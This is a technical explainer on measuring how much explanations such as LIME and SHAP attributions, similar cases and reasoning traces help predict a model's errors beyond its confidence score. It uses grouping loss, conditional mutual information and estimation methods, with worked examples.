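# Measuring how much explanations predict model errors beyond confidence scores

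## What does it mean to predict a model's errors beyond its confidence?

Machine-learning models often give each prediction a confidence score, which should track the chance that the prediction is right. Many can also give an explanation, such as a list of the words or symptoms that mattered most, a few similar cases from the training data, or a page of written reasoning. Both can help a person find the model's mistakes. Since the score usually takes little or no extra work to get, an explanation's practical value depends on how much it helps someone who already has the score find those mistakes.

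Suppose a model that reads patient records predicts flu for two patients, each with 70% confidence, and the doctor has time to check only one of them. The confidence scores don't help the doctor choose, but explanations can if they differ between the two patients and that difference is related to whether the model is right. Say the first prediction rests on sneezing and a headache, and the second on the patient's ID number, which happened to correlate with the diagnosis in the training data (both details come from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's 2016 paper, *Why Should I Trust You?*). If past predictions made with 70% confidence were right 80% of the time when they rested on symptoms, but only 60% of the time when they rested on the ID number, the doctor should check the second patient. If both groups were right 70% of the time, the model's use of the ID number may still be a good reason to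 retrain it, but it doesn't help the doctor choose between these patients.

*Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) uses the same split of 70% into 60% and 80% to illustrate grouping loss, which arises when cases with the same confidence have different true chances of being right. An explanation can help the doctor only where such differences exist.

### Correctness, confidence and explanation

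Let T be the correctness of the model's prediction (1 if right, 0 if wrong), S the confidence score attached to it, and Z the explanation, meaning anything shown about why the model made that prediction. The extra information in the explanation is the conditional mutual information I(T; Z | S), which measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about T when S is already known. It is zero when, at every confidence score, right and wrong predictions come with the same distribution of explanations.

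One objection to this idea comes from *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025), which proves that an explanation computed from the input and the prediction adds nothing for an ideal agent who already has both, because such an agent knows how inputs relate to outcomes and draws every inference the data allow. The proof does not imply that I(T; Z | S) is zero, because S is a single number. A score of 70% leaves out much of a patient's record, and the explanation may restore some of it. Doctors are also not ideal agents, and may notice in a short list of symptoms what they would miss in the full record.

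### Where the confidence score comes from

A classifier's confidence score is usually its largest softmax probability. Softmax, applied in the network's last layer, turns the raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1, with one number for each possible answer. If a cell image gets 0.7 for "abnormal" and 0.3 for "normal", the classifier labels it abnormal with confidence 0.7.

Companies that sell access to large language models often withhold these probabilities, so researchers instead ask the model for a number, called its stated confidence. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had each model reply with an option and a confidence from 0 to 100. They graded the stated confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and T. Five models did worse than a guesser who picks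 one of the four options at random and always states 25%.

Measuring agreement requires several attempts at the same question. If a model answers eight times and six of the answers are 42, the agreement is 6/8, or 0.75. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* that this measure is coarse when there are few attempts, since with two it can only be 0.5 or 1. It also takes a lot of compute for reasoning models, because they generate a long stretch of text on every attempt.

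### What counts as an explanation

An attribution is a score that indicates how much an input feature, such as a word or pixel, contributed to a prediction. LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many copies of the input with some words missing, runs the model on each copy, and fits a weighted sum to the results, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. Each word's weight in that sum is its attribution. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. They found that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

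*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. SHAP starts from a base value, the model's expected output before any features are known. It then reveals the features one at a time and records how much the expected output changes at each step. Because a feature's effect can depend on the order, its attribution is the average change over all orders (in practice, SHAP approximates this average). The attributions and the base value add up exactly to the model's output. For the flu patient, a base value of 40% might be adjusted by +25 points for sneezing, +15 for the headache and −10 for the absence of fatigue, giving 70%.

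Similar training examples are another kind of explanation. In a medical test case, Guo and colleagues used either the nearest case for which the model predicts the same label or the nearest one for which it predicts a different label. A doctor who sees that the model got the neighbouring cases wrong has some reason to doubt its prediction for this one too. Participants in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reasoned this way, and treated errors on both displayed examples as a strong sign of unreliability.

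A language model's explanation is often its reasoning trace, the text it writes before its final answer. In *U-Space* (2026), the median trace behind a wrong answer was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median trace behind a right one, depending on the benchmark. The two length distributions overlap considerably. The comparison also does not hold confidence fixed, so it does not yet show that length helps predict errors beyond what S already predicts.

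How much a reasoning trace adds to a confidence score can depend on when the model gives the score. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains models to state their confidence both before and after reasoning. The first score estimates the chance that the model will solve the problem at all, and the second estimates the chance that this particular answer is right. Because the model can draw on the whole trace for the second score, the same trace might add a lot to the first and very little to the second. A measurement of extra information is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which score was the baseline.

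### Calibration, AUROC and selective prediction

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the fraction of predictions that are right, so 70 of 100 predictions made at 70% confidence should be right. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave several commercial models a small chart-reading quiz, with 102 graded answers per model. GPT-5.6 Sol stated 97.9% confidence on average and got 97.1% right, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 97.8% and got 84.3% right. A user who saw only the stated confidence could not have known that Gemini was much less accurate.

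Good calibration alone does not help anyone find errors. A model that gets 70 of 100 questions right and states 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but, as Finlay and colleagues note of this kind of score, its confidence gives no information about which answers are likely to be wrong.

AUROC measures the other property, the ability to rank. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as one half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three right answers have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and two wrong answers have scores of 0.7 and 0.5. The right answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, and the sixth pair is tied at 0.7, so the AUROC is 5.5/6, or about 0.92. The tie is the same problem the doctor had. If an explanation correctly showed that the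 wrong answer at 0.7 was more doubtful than the right one, using it to break the tie would raise the AUROC to 1. Rescaling the confidence score could not break the tie.

A model's stated confidence can help rank its answers even when it is very badly calibrated. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometry that it could settle, with a probability of success for each. The average stated probability on the 87 conjectures in the main analysis was 61.7%. The model solved only nine (10.3%), but the AUROC was still 0.714. It solved four of the 17 conjectures with stated probabilities of 75% or more, and five of the other 70. Nine successes allow only a rough estimate, but someone with a limited budget would have done better to start with the conjectures that had the highest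 stated probabilities. On more ordinary questions, Del and colleagues found average AUROCs between 0.69 and 0.74 for the stated confidence of three open reasoning models after a single attempt. Scores at that level are well above chance but leave many errors that an explanation could help predict.

In selective prediction, a system answers only the cases ranked as most reliable and withholds the rest, often to pass them to a person. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the result by its coverage, the share of cases the system answers, and its selective risk, the error rate among those answers. If a model makes 20 errors in 100 predictions, and 14 of them are among the 30 least confident predictions, withholding those 30 leaves six errors in 70 and lowers the error rate from 20% to under 9%. In one of their experiments, a classifier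 with about 94% accuracy on small photographs in ten categories could keep its error rate below 1% while answering 78% of the time.

The order of the confidence scores matters here too. Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, studied which images of cervical cells a model could clear alone and which it should refer to a specialist. They compared the better of two networks with the average of both. The single network could answer 18.3% of cases before its first error, and the average could answer 72.8%. Yet the average was worse calibrated, with a typical gap between confidence and accuracy of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the single network. An explanation therefore has to improve the ranking to help find errors, which is a separate task from making a confidence score such as 70% more accurate.

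### Three questions that are easy to mistake for this one

Much research on explanations concerns their faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation identifies what drove the prediction. LIME measures fidelity by how closely its weighted sum reproduces the model's outputs on the altered copies. This test doesn't use the true answer, so a perfectly faithful explanation can look the same whether the prediction is right or wrong, in which case it has no bearing on T.

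Other studies ask whether people like an explanation or find it convincing. In the user study reported in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants rated reasoning traces the least helpful type of explanation and favoured justifications that had no connection with how the model had reached its answer. The more an explanation persuaded people that the answer was correct, the worse they became at spotting wrong answers. An explanation's popularity is thus a poor guide to how much extra information it contains, and more popular explanations may even contain less. Whether people can use an explanation to make better decisions is a separate question. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that explanations did not significantly improve decisions people made with AI help. The explanations may still have contained useful information that nobody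 managed to use.

The most closely related question is whether an explanation predicts errors when confidence is ignored. This test is too easy because an explanation can pass it by repeating the confidence score. The explanation "the model is 70% confident" predicts errors exactly as well as the score does and adds nothing to it. Real explanations can do much the same less obviously. SHAP attributions and their base value add up to the model's output, so when that output is the top softmax probability, anyone who has them can recover the confidence score by addition. A program that learned to predict errors from SHAP values alone could do well using only the information in the confidence score. Guo and colleagues' medical example has a related limit. They found that similar cases carried more information about a patient's disease than LIME or SHAP attributions did, but the comparison was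 with an agent who knew nothing about the individual patient. Without a confidence baseline, the result can't show information beyond confidence, and it concerns the disease rather than the model's correctness.

Leaving confidence out can also hide a real relationship between explanations and errors. For example, long reasoning might signal fewer errors when a model is unsure and more errors when it is sure. If all the answers are pooled, these effects could cancel, and length would look useless even though it helps predict errors at every level of confidence.

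To measure what explanations add to confidence scores, researchers can compare error predictors that all receive the confidence score. An error predictor is a second model that learns to predict whether the first model's answer is right. *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* (Ye and Durrett, 2021) makes this comparison for models that answer questions about a passage of text. One error predictor used the probabilities of the top five answers, the lengths of the passage and the answer, and grammatical facts about the words, such as which were proper nouns. Another used all of this plus the LIME or SHAP attributions of those words. Since both had the same confidence information, any advantage of the second has to come from the attributions.

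## How much can a confidence score leave out?

Grouping loss is one of three parts of a confidence score's total loss. Another part comes from scores that are too high or too low on average, and the third comes from outcomes that nobody could predict from the input. Perez-Lebel and colleagues take this split from a 2015 paper by Meelis Kull and Peter Flach.

The split needs two quantities besides the score S and the correctness T. C is the share of right predictions among all cases with that score, and Q is the chance that one particular prediction is right given everything in the input, X. For the Brier score, the split is

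E[(S − T)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)]

where E stands for the average over all cases. The first term on the right is the calibration loss. The second is the grouping loss, the spread of true chances among cases with the same score. The third is the irreducible loss, which remains even for someone who knows Q exactly.

*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with no irreducible loss. A language model gets 80% of its answers right, and in every wrong answer it confuses minutes with hours. If the model gives all its answers a confidence of 0.9, the Brier score is 0.17. Lowering the confidence to 0.8 makes the model perfectly calibrated and reduces the Brier score to 0.16, the lowest that any single confidence value can achieve. The remaining 0.16 is all grouping loss, because anyone who could spot the questions with this confusion would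 know which answers were wrong.

Changing 0.9 to 0.8 is an example of recalibration, which replaces each score with a number that depends only on that score. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) shows that the best replacement for S is C. Replacing S with C removes the calibration loss and leaves the other two terms unchanged.

Recalibration can increase grouping loss. Suppose predictions scored 0.6 and 0.8 are right 60% and 80% of the time, and a recalibration map gives both groups a score of 0.7. If the groups are equally large, the new score is calibrated, but it no longer distinguishes the more accurate group from the less accurate one. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that grouping loss grows whenever a map merges scores with different accuracies, and stays the same when every old score gets its own new value.

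### From grouping loss to extra information

Log loss is another way to grade a probability. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that under log loss, the grouping loss equals I(T; X | S), the number of bits that the full input X adds about correctness T once the score S is known. An explanation derived from the input can supply some of those bits.

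To see how many, compare two forecasters. One knows only S and forecasts C. The other also sees the explanation Z, and forecasts the share of right predictions among cases with the same score and the same explanation. Their average log losses are H(T | S) and H(T | S, Z), the uncertainty about T that remains for each of them. The gap is the extra information, by definition:

H(T | S) − H(T | S, Z) = I(T; Z | S)

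The second forecaster still lacks the rest of the input, so the grouping loss is the sum of what the explanation supplies and what it leaves out:

I(T; X | S) = I(T; Z | S) + I(T; X | S, Z)

Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove a split of the same form for the Brier score. The explained part is the variance in accuracy between groups that share a score but differ in another way, such as their explanation. The unexplained part can't be negative, so the explained part is a lower bound on the grouping loss. Recalibration can't reduce the grouping loss, because a recalibrated score contains no information that S lacks.

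### A worked example

Suppose a model makes 200 predictions at 70% confidence. 100 of them have explanation type a, and 60 of these are right. The other 100 have type b, and 80 of these are right. These proportions match the earlier flu example, where the ID number is type a and the symptoms are type b.

For an event with probability p, the uncertainty in bits is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). At p = 0.7, this is 0.881 bits. After seeing the explanation, a reader has 0.971 bits of uncertainty for type a and 0.722 bits for type b, or 0.846 on average. The explanation therefore adds about 0.035 bits of information. Type a increases the reader's uncertainty, but type b reduces it by more.

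The variance explained is 0.01, since each group's accuracy lies 0.1 from the average and 0.1² is 0.01. Using the explanation lowers the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.20.

To compute the AUROC, we pair each of the 140 right predictions with each of the 60 wrong ones, which makes 8,400 pairs. In 3,200 of them, the right prediction has type b and the wrong one has type a, so the explanation ranks them correctly. Another 4,000 pairs are ties, which count one half each. The AUROC within this group is 5,200/8,400, or about 0.62. The confidence score alone gives 0.5 because it is the same for all 200 predictions.

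A gain of 0.035 bits sounds negligible, but someone with time to check half the predictions would notice it. Checking all those of type a finds 40 of the 60 errors, while checking 100 at random finds about 30. The same calculation for other splits, all with an average accuracy of 70%, gives:

| Accuracy with type a / type b | Extra information (bits) | Variance explained | AUROC within the group | Errors found by checking type a |
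|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 30 of 60 |
| 60% / 80% | 0.035 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 40 of 60 |
| 50% / 90% | 0.147 | 0.04 | 0.74 | 50 of 60 |
| 40% / 100% | 0.396 | 0.09 | 0.86 | 60 of 60 |

I(T; Z | S) is an average over all the confidence scores in a dataset. If only a tenth of the predictions had a confidence of 70%, and explanations added no information about the rest, the 0.035 bits at that confidence would become an average of 0.0035 bits over the dataset. A very small average can therefore hide a useful signal in cases where the model is unsure.

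Whether the information changes any decision depends on the losses from checking answers and from accepting wrong ones. Dey and colleagues assign a loss of c to checking an answer and a loss of 1 to accepting a wrong one, so a person should accept an answer when its chance of being right is at least 1 − c. With or without the explanations, the person should check all 200 predictions if c is 0.10 and accept them all if c is 0.50. If c is 0.25, a person who sees only the confidence score should check everything, for a loss of 0.25 per prediction. A person who also sees the explanations should accept the type b predictions, which have an expected loss of 0.20, and the average loss falls to 0.225. In this example, the explanations reduce the expected loss only when the threshold 1 − c lies between 0.6 and 0.8.

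*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) proves a related bound on how much grouping loss worsens decisions. At a given score, the bound is zero until the grouping loss passes a threshold, and then rises in proportion to the excess. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures the value of a signal as the best expected payoff from using it together with an agent's decisions, minus the best expected payoff from using the decisions alone. If the confidence score replaces the decisions, this difference is the counterpart of extra information for a person with known costs.

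### Can an explanation add to the input it came from?

Guo and colleagues use a theorem of David Blackwell's to prove that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal agent. If someone makes one signal out of another without consulting the truth again, the new signal can't support better decisions than the original. In the notation used here, I(T; Z | X, answer) = 0. This also covers reasoning traces sampled at random, because the random choices add no information about the right answer beyond what the question already contains.

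The proof does not cover readers who see only the confidence score, or readers who are not ideal. An explanation can be useful just because the reader has limited computing power. Suppose a model answers "no" with 70% confidence when asked whether 8,051 is prime. An ideal reader can work out the answer from the question alone. A person might need several minutes to find a factor, but if the explanation is "83 × 97", they can confirm that the model is right with one multiplication. Similar training examples can help in another way, by showing labels that the reader may never have seen.

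The same proof also applies to confidence scores. Guo and colleagues derive as a corollary that an ideal agent who has all the model's inputs gains nothing from the model's prediction. Such an agent would also gain nothing from a confidence score calculated from those inputs. Anyone who finds confidence scores useful is therefore already assuming that readers are not ideal agents.

The upper limit on extra information has a related problem. When each question has one right answer, the question and the model's answer together determine whether the model is right. Q is then always 0 or 1, the irreducible loss is zero, and the grouping loss is all the uncertainty that remains after seeing the score. (If the model samples its answers at random, X has to include the answer.) In the worked example, the limit would be the full 0.881 bits, of which the explanation supplies 0.035. The limit would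 be the same for an excellent explanation and a useless one, so it is almost no help in judging either. Usable information, the part that a particular class of predictors can extract, is a more informative measure.

An explanation can convey far less than the limit. Guo and colleagues' test case on disease, which had no confidence baseline, found that full use of the patient's data raised an ideal agent's expected score by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of its score without any data. LIME, SHAP and the two kinds of similar cases each raised the score by much less on their own.

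### Measurements on image and topic classifiers

Perez-Lebel and colleagues looked for grouping loss in pretrained networks. They sorted predictions into 15 bins by confidence, then used a decision tree to split each bin into groups based on the values in the network's last hidden layer. They grew the trees on half the data and measured each group's accuracy on the other half. The differences in accuracy between groups in the same bin, corrected for chance and bin width, give a lower bound on the grouping loss.

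For images, they tested 15 networks trained on ImageNet-1K, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 pictures of 200 of those categories in other forms, such as paintings, toys, tattoos and origami. For text, they used BART, a language model fine-tuned to judge statements such as "This text is about Science & Mathematics". The fine-tuning covered five topics, and they tested the model on those and five others. The table shows BART and the image networks with the highest and lowest grouping loss on ImageNet-R.

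| Model and test data | Accuracy | Calibration loss | Grouping loss (lower bound) | Grouping loss after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Tiny, ImageNet-R | 29.0% | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| ConvNeXt Tiny, ImageNet-1K | 82.1% | 0.028 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet-R | 12.6% | 0.063 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet-1K | 56.5% | 0.001 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| BART, new topics | 71.1% | 0.091 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
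| BART, familiar topics | 88.2% | 0.026 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The corrections can push an estimate slightly below zero. Recalibration reduced the calibration loss to 0.000 in all six rows but hardly changed the grouping loss. ConvNeXt Tiny's grouping loss of 0.036 is more than three times the 0.01 in the worked example. Since 0.19² is about 0.036, the accuracy of the groups typically differed by about 19 percentage points from the average at the same confidence.

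Distribution shift is a more likely reason for the contrast between the two datasets than the difference in accuracy. A more accurate model leaves less variance to explain, but the variance of T falls only from about 0.21 at 29% accuracy to 0.15 at 82%, which is too small a drop to account for the one from 0.036 to 0.002. Within ImageNet-R, the networks did better than their confidence implied on sketches and worse on embroidery, cartoons and tattoos, so an explanation that revealed that a picture was a tattoo could have helped predict errors.

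Mixing several kinds of shift can hide the effect. The estimate for a larger ConvNeXt was 0.030 on photographs with artificial snow, but 0.016 when each photograph had one of 19 corruptions chosen at random. Perez-Lebel and colleagues suggest that differences in accuracy caused by one corruption may offset those caused by another.

The near-zero results on familiar data may miss grouping loss that is there. The true loss on ImageNet-1K is probably large, because a person who recognises the object in a photograph can often tell at once whether the network's label is right, but a decision tree with access to the last hidden layer failed to find it. For ImageNet-R and the new topics, the groups came from hidden values and not from explanations. Those results therefore show that an explanation had room to add something, but not that LIME, SHAP or any other method would have done so. *Epistemic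 Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models* (Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan, 2026) has since introduced lower-bound estimators designed to need fewer examples.

### Measurements on language models

In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) applied the tree method to open models from the LLaMA and Mistral families. They asked the models about 10,000 questions of each of three kinds: people's birth years, the founders of businesses and the composers of songs. They tested stated confidence and a form of agreement based on how rarely a model's repeated answers contradicted its first one.

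Mistral-7B's stated confidence in its answers about composers was far too high. Recalibration cut the calibration loss from 0.947 to below 0.001, but the grouping loss only went from 0.096 to 0.091. The researchers then let a tree sort the questions into eight groups, using the model's internal representation of each question, and recalibrated every group separately. The grouping loss fell to 0.009, and the Brier score improved from 0.341 to 0.266. For birth years, the same step improved the Brier score only from 0.111 to 0.110. (Some of the Brier scores in this study exceed 1, which suggests a scale twice as wide as the one used above, so the figures are not directly comparable with those for images.)

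The amount left out also depended on the choice of confidence score. On composers, Mistral-7B's grouping loss after recalibration was 0.091 for stated confidence and 0.011 for agreement. For LLaMA-7B the order was reversed, with 0.021 for stated confidence and 0.088 for agreement. In both models, the confidence measure with the worse Brier score after recalibration left out more. An explanation that adds a lot to one confidence score may thus add little to another from the same model.

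Some of the hidden differences were easy to describe in words. Mistral-7B's agreement scores for birth dates matched its accuracy well overall and for American and French people, but were badly wrong for almost all Indian and Chinese people. A user who knew the person's nationality could have judged the answer better than one who saw only the score.

Dey and colleagues ran a newer comparison on four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They trained an error predictor on each model's hidden states (the values inside the network as it handles a question) and its answer probabilities. They then reduced the predictor's output to an order-preserving function of the confidence score alone. On 3,270 yes-or-no questions, this raised the Brier score by 0.012 to 0.017 for all four models. On 1,172 science questions, the difference was clear for only one model, at 0.010.

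Discarding the hidden states accounted for only part of that loss. Dey and colleagues compared the full error predictor with one that had no hidden states but did have the probabilities of all the options and which one the model chose. Hidden states clearly improved prediction in only two of eight comparisons, by 0.008 and 0.011. The model's ordinary outputs may contain some of what a single score leaves out, so a test of explanations should include those outputs in the baseline. Better forecasts did not always lead to better decisions. For the Llama model on the science questions, the predictor with hidden states led to costlier choices about which answers to check than a simpler one without them, at every checking cost the researchers tried.

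Confidence scores for computer code can leave out nearly everything about whether a program will pass its tests. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) took its scores from the probabilities that models gave to the tokens in their programs. Recalibration greatly reduced the Brier scores, but the recalibrated scores were hardly better than predicting the benchmark's overall pass rate for every program. On BigCodeBench, one of the two benchmarks, the improvement over that constant was generally close to zero and at most about 1% to 2%. The scores therefore left almost all the uncertainty about which programs would pass, which running the tests would have resolved.

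## How is the extra information estimated from data?

Researchers can estimate the extra information by training two error predictors, one on the confidence score alone and one on both the score and the explanation. They then compare the two on cases left out of training.

### The standard design

1. Collect several thousand of the model's predictions on cases with known answers, and record the correctness T, the confidence score S and the explanation Z for each. Divide the cases at random into a calibration set, a training set and a test set.
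2. On the calibration set, recalibrate S by fitting a curve that maps each score to the accuracy of predictions with that score.
3. On the training set, train one error predictor on the recalibrated score, and another of the same kind on the recalibrated score and the explanation.
4. On the test set, compute the average log loss of both. The estimate is the loss without the explanation minus the loss with it.

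Giving both error predictors the original score as well guards against a recalibration curve that merges different scores.

The estimate also requires converting each explanation into a set of numbers. Guo and colleagues warn that using raw images or text can make the result look perfect, because hardly any explanation occurs twice and a flexible method can memorise the outcome for each one. They group explanations into clusters and choose the clustering that works best on held-out cases, provided it doesn't do much better on the training cases.

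In the worked example with 200 predictions at 70% confidence, the log losses of ideal error predictors would differ by 0.035 bits on average. But the difference on a single case ranges from −0.58 to +0.42 bits, so the average is noisy. With 200 test cases, its standard error is 0.022 bits, almost two thirds of the 0.035-bit gain. A 95% margin of error of 0.01 bits would require about 3,700 test cases.

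### Usable information

The difference in log loss depends on what kind of error predictor the researchers train. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines information relative to the kind of predictor used. Its motivating example is an encrypted message about an opponent's plans. In standard information theory, the message has high mutual information with the plans, but it is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it.

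The theory therefore starts by fixing a class of predictors V, such as all logistic regressions. H_V(T | S) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V can reach when it knows S. The usable information in the explanation is then

I_V(Z → T | S) = H_V(T | S) − H_V(T | S, Z)

If V contains every possible function, this equals I(T; Z | S). *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023) proves that, with ideal predictors, the average fall in log loss from adding a feature, measured on data, is an unbiased estimate of the conditional mutual information.

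*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) introduced the version with a baseline variable to measure what the deeper layers of a language model add to its first layer, which represents each word without its context. Earlier studies trained one small classifier on the deeper layer and another on the first layer, then subtracted one classifier's performance from the other's. This penalises the deeper layer for any information it has lost, even if the first layer still supplies it. Hewitt and colleagues instead gave the first layer to both classifiers and the deeper layer to only one.

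In a model called ELMo, the older method found 0.20 bits of information about a word's part of speech in one layer and 0.16 in the next. When both classifiers received the first layer, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent drop came from information already in the first layer.

The same mistake is possible with explanations. If the confidence score alone provides 0.10 bits of information about correctness and the explanation alone provides 0.04, subtracting the first from the second gives −0.06. The explanation may still add as much as 0.04 bits to what the score provides, or more if the two together provide information that neither provides alone.

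Hewitt and colleagues prove that usable information can't be negative, as long as V always includes a predictor that ignores the explanation. An estimate from a test set can still be negative, because the trained predictor may have fitted noise in the explanations or the test cases may be unrepresentative. So a negative estimate isn't evidence that the explanation is harmful.

There is no single correct choice of V. Hewitt and colleagues deliberately take no position on which is best, and used linear classifiers in their experiments. A linear predictor may miss a pattern that a neural network would find, so a result of zero applies only to the kind of predictor tested.

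### When the difference is a lower bound

Sources disagree about whether usable information can exceed mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024) states that usable information is smaller than mutual information when the class of predictors is limited, while Zhu and Rudzicz (2023), in *Measuring Information in Text Explanations*, describe it as neither a lower nor an upper bound on mutual information. This matters here because a confidence baseline can make the estimate higher than the true value.

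Let L(S) and L(S, Z) be the expected log losses of the two trained error predictors. Then

L(S) − L(S, Z) = I(T; Z | S) + [L(S) − H(T | S)] − [L(S, Z) − H(T | S, Z)]

Each bracket is the amount by which one predictor falls short of the ideal, and neither can be negative. If the predictor without explanations is ideal, its bracket is zero and the difference is a lower bound on I(T; Z | S). This condition is easy to meet when there is no baseline variable, because the ideal forecast is then the overall accuracy. When the baseline contains a confidence score, the predictor has to learn how accuracy varies with that score. If it learns this badly, part of the difference can come from the explanation correcting that error rather than adding information beyond the score.

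Suppose a model's scores are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 equally often, with accuracies of 60%, 90% and 60%. A logistic regression on the score can only make its forecast rise or fall steadily, so its best fit is a constant forecast of 70%, with a log loss of 0.881 bits. If we add an explanation that only indicates whether the score was 0.7, the regression can fit all three accuracies, and its loss falls to 0.804 bits. The apparent gain is 0.078 bits, more than twice that of the worked example, even though the explanation contains nothing that isn't in the score.

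Step 2 of the design is meant to prevent this. A single score is easy to calibrate with a few thousand cases and a flexible curve, so the baseline can get close to ideal. Predicting errors from a whole explanation is much harder, so that predictor will usually fall further short of its ideal. With a well-fitted baseline, the estimate of the extra information is therefore likely to be too low.

### Comparing groups with the same confidence

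A more transparent method is to sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare their accuracy across explanation types within each bin. The result is the part of the grouping loss that the explanation accounts for, on the scale of the Brier score. Perez-Lebel and colleagues grouped predictions by a network's hidden values, but their formulas also work for groups based on explanations.

The plug-in estimate is the squared difference between each group's observed accuracy and that of the whole bin, averaged over cases. It is too high on average because observed accuracies differ by chance. Suppose 120 predictions each have a 70% chance of being right, and an irrelevant explanation divides them into ten groups of 12. The true value is zero, but the plug-in estimate will average about 0.016, which is larger than the true value of 0.01 in the worked example.

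The debiased estimate subtracts the spread that chance would produce. For a bin with n cases and accuracy p, in which group j has n_j cases and accuracy p_j, it is

Σ (n_j/n)(p_j − p)² − [Σ (n_j/n) p_j(1 − p_j)/(n_j − 1) − p(1 − p)/(n − 1)]

In the worked example, with 60 of 100 right in one group and 80 of 100 in the other, debiasing lowers the plug-in estimate from 0.010 to 0.009. With six of ten and eight of ten right, the plug-in estimate is still 0.010, but the debiased estimate is −0.001. Twenty cases are too few to show that the groups differ.

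Binning the scores also makes the estimate too high, because each bin mixes scores with different accuracies. In a bin from 0.6 to 0.8 with calibrated, evenly spread scores, an explanation that only indicates whether the score is above 0.7 splits the bin into groups that are about 65% and 75% accurate. The explanation then seems to explain a variance of 0.0025, even though it adds no information beyond the exact score.

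Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that binning raises the grouping loss by exactly the variance of the calibrated scores inside the bins. For evenly spread scores, this increase is the bin width squared divided by 12, or about 0.0033 with five bins and 0.0004 with 15. They estimate the increase from a smooth calibration curve and subtract it. Based on simulations, they recommend around 15 bins, with about a dozen cases per group.

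This method shows at which confidence levels an explanation helps. But it needs a small number of groups, so it misses differences between explanations in the same group.

### Testing whether there is any gain

A likelihood-ratio test can check whether an estimated gain could be due to chance. It compares two logistic regressions fitted to the same cases, one with only the confidence score and one that adds the explanation's features. The test statistic is twice the logarithm of the ratio of the data's probability under the larger regression to its probability under the smaller one. If the explanation adds nothing, this statistic follows a known distribution in large samples.

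For the 200 predictions in the worked example, the statistic is about 9.7, and chance alone would produce a value at least that high about once in 500 times. For 50 predictions in the same proportions, the statistic is 2.4, which chance would match or exceed about once in eight times. So the test can detect a gain with far fewer cases than the standard design needs to measure the size of the gain.

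Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013), in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, simulated the same problem in medicine, testing whether a new blood marker improves on 15 existing ones. The test should declare a useless marker significant 5% of the time, but did so 10.3% of the time with 90 patients and 5.5% with 960. For a marker that raised the best possible AUROC from 0.841 to 0.861, the test detected the improvement in 60% of simulated studies with 90 patients and 95% of those with 240. An explanation can have more features than there were markers in that study, so small samples are at least as risky here. The test also assumes that the regression has the right shape, so it would have given a significant result for the empty explanation in the three-score example.

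Many studies compare AUROCs instead, often with DeLong's test, which accounts for the fact that both predictors ranked the same cases. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* argues against this practice when one regression includes all the variables in the other, and recommends a likelihood-ratio or similar test. Chen and colleagues reply that the simulations behind this advice evaluated the regressions on their own training data, which violates the assumptions of DeLong's test. In their own simulations, with fixed predictors and independent test data, DeLong's test had a false-positive rate close to 5%.

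DeLong's test compares how well two particular trained predictors rank cases. A result near zero may therefore mean that the predictor with explanations had too little training data, rather than that the explanations were uninformative.

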